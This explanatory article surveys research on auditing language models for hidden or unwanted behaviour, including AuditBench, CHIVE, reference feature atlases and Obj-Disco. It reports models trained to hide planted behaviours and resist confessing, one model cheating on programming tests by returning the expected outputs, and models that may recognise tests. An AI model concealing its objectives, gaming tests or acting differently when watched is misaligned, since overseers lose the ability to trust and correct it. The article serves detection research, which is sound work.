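Five of the tools used the model's internal activity. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and one towards confession. The other three were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

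| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average change from plain chat with the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less thorough | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Less thorough | Almost none (about 34% with and without) |
| Documents | More thorough | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | More thorough | 3.8 points lower |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. But the average hides a large difference between the tools. In the first group, honesty steering did 11 points worse than plain chat. Without it, the average for the other four tools is about 51%, a gain of 11 points. The activation oracle and confession steering did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added little in any group.

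The success rate of the best tool overall, assisted document continuation, also depended on how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits for the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% for the models trained on demonstrations. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own flaw may produce similar documents when asked to continue one. An auditor who doesn't know how a flaw arose can't assume the higher rate will apply.

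The hardest group combined demonstrations with the more thorough training. Average success there was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator audit a model that had been trained on documents and expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. The sparse autoencoder displayed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16. But the activation oracle led to 14 successes, and two of the assisted tools led to 15 each without using the model's internals.

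This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. The published results include such models, so the success rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on new ones.

### When evidence does not help

Some tools revealed relevant evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

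The investigator often used a tool badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the audits that offered document continuation, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway. People neglect tools too. In the bird study, only half of the practitioners opened the query tab. But training and a better interface could lead people to use tools more, so the investigator's habits are a poor guide to how much a trained person would use a tool.

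Misleading output also drew the investigator away from approaches that worked. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these audits, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. One model withheld information from users who might harm animals. The investigator found this in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone but in only 37 with the summaries. Honesty steering caused a similar problem because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

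This reason plausibly applies to people. In the apartment-price experiments, visible weights seem to have distracted people from an obviously odd apartment. A false confession from a language model would be harder to ignore than a column of weights.

The investigator sometimes misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

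People have had the same difficulty with images. Students in Johnson and colleagues' study wrote descriptions that fitted a group of errors well but were often wrong about the cause, and participants in Müller's study disliked a bad concept but could not say what it was. Of the three reasons, this one therefore has the best support from research on people, although none of that research involved language models. A programmer might well recognise the cheating from a feature about test formats, or might miss it as the investigator did.

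### Ten guesses and no sound models

An audit counted as successful if one of the ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. In practice, somebody would have to test all ten, and a company would not delay a release because of a list that was mostly wrong. The investigator could also succeed by including common faults, such as flattery, on every list.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. The original Llama model presumably has faults of its own. If the investigator reported one of those, the guess counted as wrong, even though a real audit should find such faults.

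Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model in a recognisable way. However, the investigator was weak by current standards. A stronger one might need less assistance because it could write its own varied inputs, or it might gain more from the internal tools.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

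In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study ordinary language models rather than models with planted behaviour. Their method, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour and uses experiments to find out what causes it.

In one example, a user gave Google's Gemma 3 27B code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma did so in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

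CHIVE carries out such investigations in four steps:

1. The software gives the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. The agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the software collects 30 new responses and another AI model counts how many show the behaviour.
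4. A further AI model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The researchers don't treat the agent's explanation as the truth, because it may be incomplete. They rely on the measured change:

effect = | rate after the edit − rate before the edit |

For the renamed parameters, the effect is |1/30 − 26/30|, or 83 percentage points.

These experiments also supply test questions for explanation tools. Each question contains a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. The researchers used true claims with an effect of at least 50 points and false ones with an effect of at most 15, to leave a clear gap between the two. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had considered each promising enough to test.

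### No uplift from three tools

An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. This is a test of simulatability with an AI observer. In some conditions the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The researchers looked for uplift, meaning better predictions than the same predictor made from the conversation alone.

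The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
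| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers got the same result with a second audited model, Qwen3-8B, and with more or fewer tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

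The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit makes no difference". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the new errors roughly offset the corrections.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, an AI judge read the descriptions that the predictor had requested and found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already tell from the conversation.

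Descriptions can mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and because xQc is one, the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

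Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test is a substitute for the cases that matter, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see the result without a tool to predict it. The predictors could not use steering, since changing the model's activations is close to running the experiment, so the test covers only tools that read activations. It doesn't rule out that better versions of these tools would help.

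### Why planted behaviour is easier to read

The researchers contrast their result with earlier audits of planted behaviour, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. AuditBench weakens that contrast, because its internal tools helped with some groups of models but hindered auditing in others. Planted behaviour still seems easier to detect with these tools, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation.

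Narrow training that plants a behaviour often leaves content in the model's activations that is unrelated to the current conversation. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word even when the user has asked about something else. An auditor can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the text, without having to work out cause and effect.

Behaviour that arises naturally may leave no such oddity. In the Twitch example, the name "xqc" was already in the prompt. An auditor needed to know which of the many things in the prompt had led to the lookup, which a list of active concepts doesn't show.

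The two kinds of experiment also set different tasks. An AuditBench investigator has to work out what the hidden behaviour is, while a CHIVE predictor is given a hypothesis and has to say whether it is true. A tool could be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at testing them, and its supporters often recommend using it to suggest them.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the causes such tools suggest are hard to guess without them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, such as a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They then asked two older Claude models to guess the cause of each behaviour from a description of it. In every case, at least 60% of attempts included the cause among the first three guesses. The test covered only four cases, chosen from one paper, and guessing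 the cause of a known behaviour is easier than noticing an unknown one. Still, the result is a good reason to compare a tool's suggestions with what a model or a person would guess without it.

### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

A method called a reference feature atlas makes direct use of the idea that planted behaviour looks out of place. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to be trained and interpreted again for every new model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one set of features on several familiar models and reuse it. For a new model, the software only fits a conversion from these features to the model's activations. It then calculates what is left over:

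*r* = *h* − D*z*

Here *h* is the new model's list of activations, *z* is the list of shared features, and D is the conversion. A second sparse autoencoder, trained only on the remainder *r*, finds features that the familiar models don't account for.

Wu and Che built two atlases from five open models, leaving Mistral out of one and Qwen out of the other. They then planted three objectives in each omitted model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six ranking runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first among the leftover features. Intervening on that part of the activations stopped the planted behaviour completely and caused no side effects on comparison prompts. On Mistral, two existing methods failed to rank the planted feature first.

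This is strong evidence that the method works for its intended purpose, but a fictional dessert is about as foreign to the other models as a behaviour can be. If all the models in the atlas share a flaw, such as a bias they learned from similar training data, the shared features will probably absorb it and the remainder will not reveal it. (The comparison with a sound network in the trojan competition had the same weakness.)

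Qwen's leftover features in the atlas also included a group that nobody had planted, related to emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Strengthening or weakening this group changed how the model discussed these subjects. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to the models they compared, and an unusual feature is not necessarily a fault.

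### Describing what training rewarded

The audits so far examine a finished model, whereas Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin look at what changed during training. In a common training method, a reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show what the reward model favours.

Their method, Obj-Disco, compares responses from several stages of training. A language model reads them and proposes short descriptions of what is increasing, such as "increase response length and verbosity". The software keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward and combines them in a weighted sum:

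reward ≈ *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Each *s* is a language model's score for how well a response fits one description, and each *w* is that description's weight. In one run, practical detail had a weight of 0.35, length had 0.27, and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" had 0.08. A response that scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on these descriptions would total 0.315 + 0.135 + 0.016, or about 0.47, before adding any constant.

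The descriptions are useful only if people can tell what counts as an example. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave 15 crowdworkers a description, a scoring guide and some scored examples, and asked them to score new responses. Across 400 judgements, their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with the language model's. This is moderate agreement, with one set of scores accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The crowdworkers and the model evidently applied the descriptions somewhat differently, even with the guide and examples.

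In another study, 20 people saw examples of how a model's responses had changed and chose which of four descriptions fitted the change. They were right 39.9% of the time when the software had picked the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random. Guessing would have given 25%.

Neither study had people look for a flaw. The test closest to an audit used an AI judge and a reward model that was meant to favour helpful answers but also rewarded some harmful ones. In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco produced at least one description that the judge classified as a sign of unwanted behaviour. A simpler method that proposed all its descriptions at once never did. The human studies make it uncertain whether a developer would interpret such a description the same way. A hurried reader might also overlook the line about illegal acts because of its weight of 0.08.

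### Explanation tools in system cards

Developers already use some of these tools on their own models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the system cards, or reports on a new model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both cards describe using interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, or was reasoning about how its work would be graded.

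Auditors most need such a tool for these questions, but nobody can check the tool on them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its answers may look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples in the two cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

The warnings seem justified. CHIVE found no uplift on questions with known answers, which is a bad sign for harder questions, though it doesn't prove that the tools fail there. A reader of a system card can reasonably treat a description of a model's internal activity as a reason to run another experiment, but it would be weak evidence for releasing the model, especially if the description is reassuring.

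### Human and AI readers of explanations

AI auditors have large practical advantages. They can read thousands of conversations and repeat an audit with a different tool. A CHIVE investigation cost about $2 in AI model fees. Using AI also spares people from inventing or reading disturbing material.

An AI auditor may fail to recognise the same problems as the model it examines, particularly if both come from the same company or learned from similar data. It may also judge harm poorly, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and what they will do with it. For example, advice to replace a medicine with a herbal supplement might look like ordinary shopping help but could be dangerous for a customer with diabetes.

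A natural compromise is to have AI search for failures while people make the decisions. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 people who looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each person worked both with and without help from AI agents that suggested questions, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With help, the average success rate of their attempts to provoke a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches.

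The people were supposed to make the final judgement, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. A company that relies on people to catch an AI auditor's mistakes may therefore get less human judgement than its procedure implies. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce each failure, and how reliable the auditing agents were. The study tested AI assistance in general and did not involve tools that explain a model's internals.

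There are also reasons to keep writing explanations for people. Someone has to answer for the decision to release a model, and a person who can't follow the evidence can only trust the AI auditor's conclusion. An explanation might also help a person more than it helps an AI agent. The CHIVE predictors could read a long conversation closely and got little from a description that repeated it, but a description that points to the right line might help a tired human reader. A confident description could just as easily mislead a person, as one misled the predictor about Twitch.

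AI agents may not need explanations to investigate a model. Barez and colleagues note that agents can also do this purely by testing the model's behaviour, and they consider it an open challenge to build tools for reading a model's internals that give agents exceptional gains.

Only an experiment with people can show whether a tool helps them, and it would have to be much larger than one with four teams. If people succeeded as often as the AI investigator did, the best AuditBench tool would raise their success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. An experiment would need about 76 audits with the tool and 76 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. For the average gain from the internal tools on the easiest models, from 40.2% to 46.9%, it would need about 860 of each.

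Researchers could use AI auditors to decide which tools deserve an expensive test with people. This would save a lot of work, but would also discard any tool that helps people but not AI auditors. The survey of planted image triggers is a reason for caution, because the pictures most useful to CLIP were among the least useful to people. A sensible selection would therefore include a few tools that did badly with AI auditors but produce something a person can easily check, such as a sparse autoencoder's features shown with the text that activates them.
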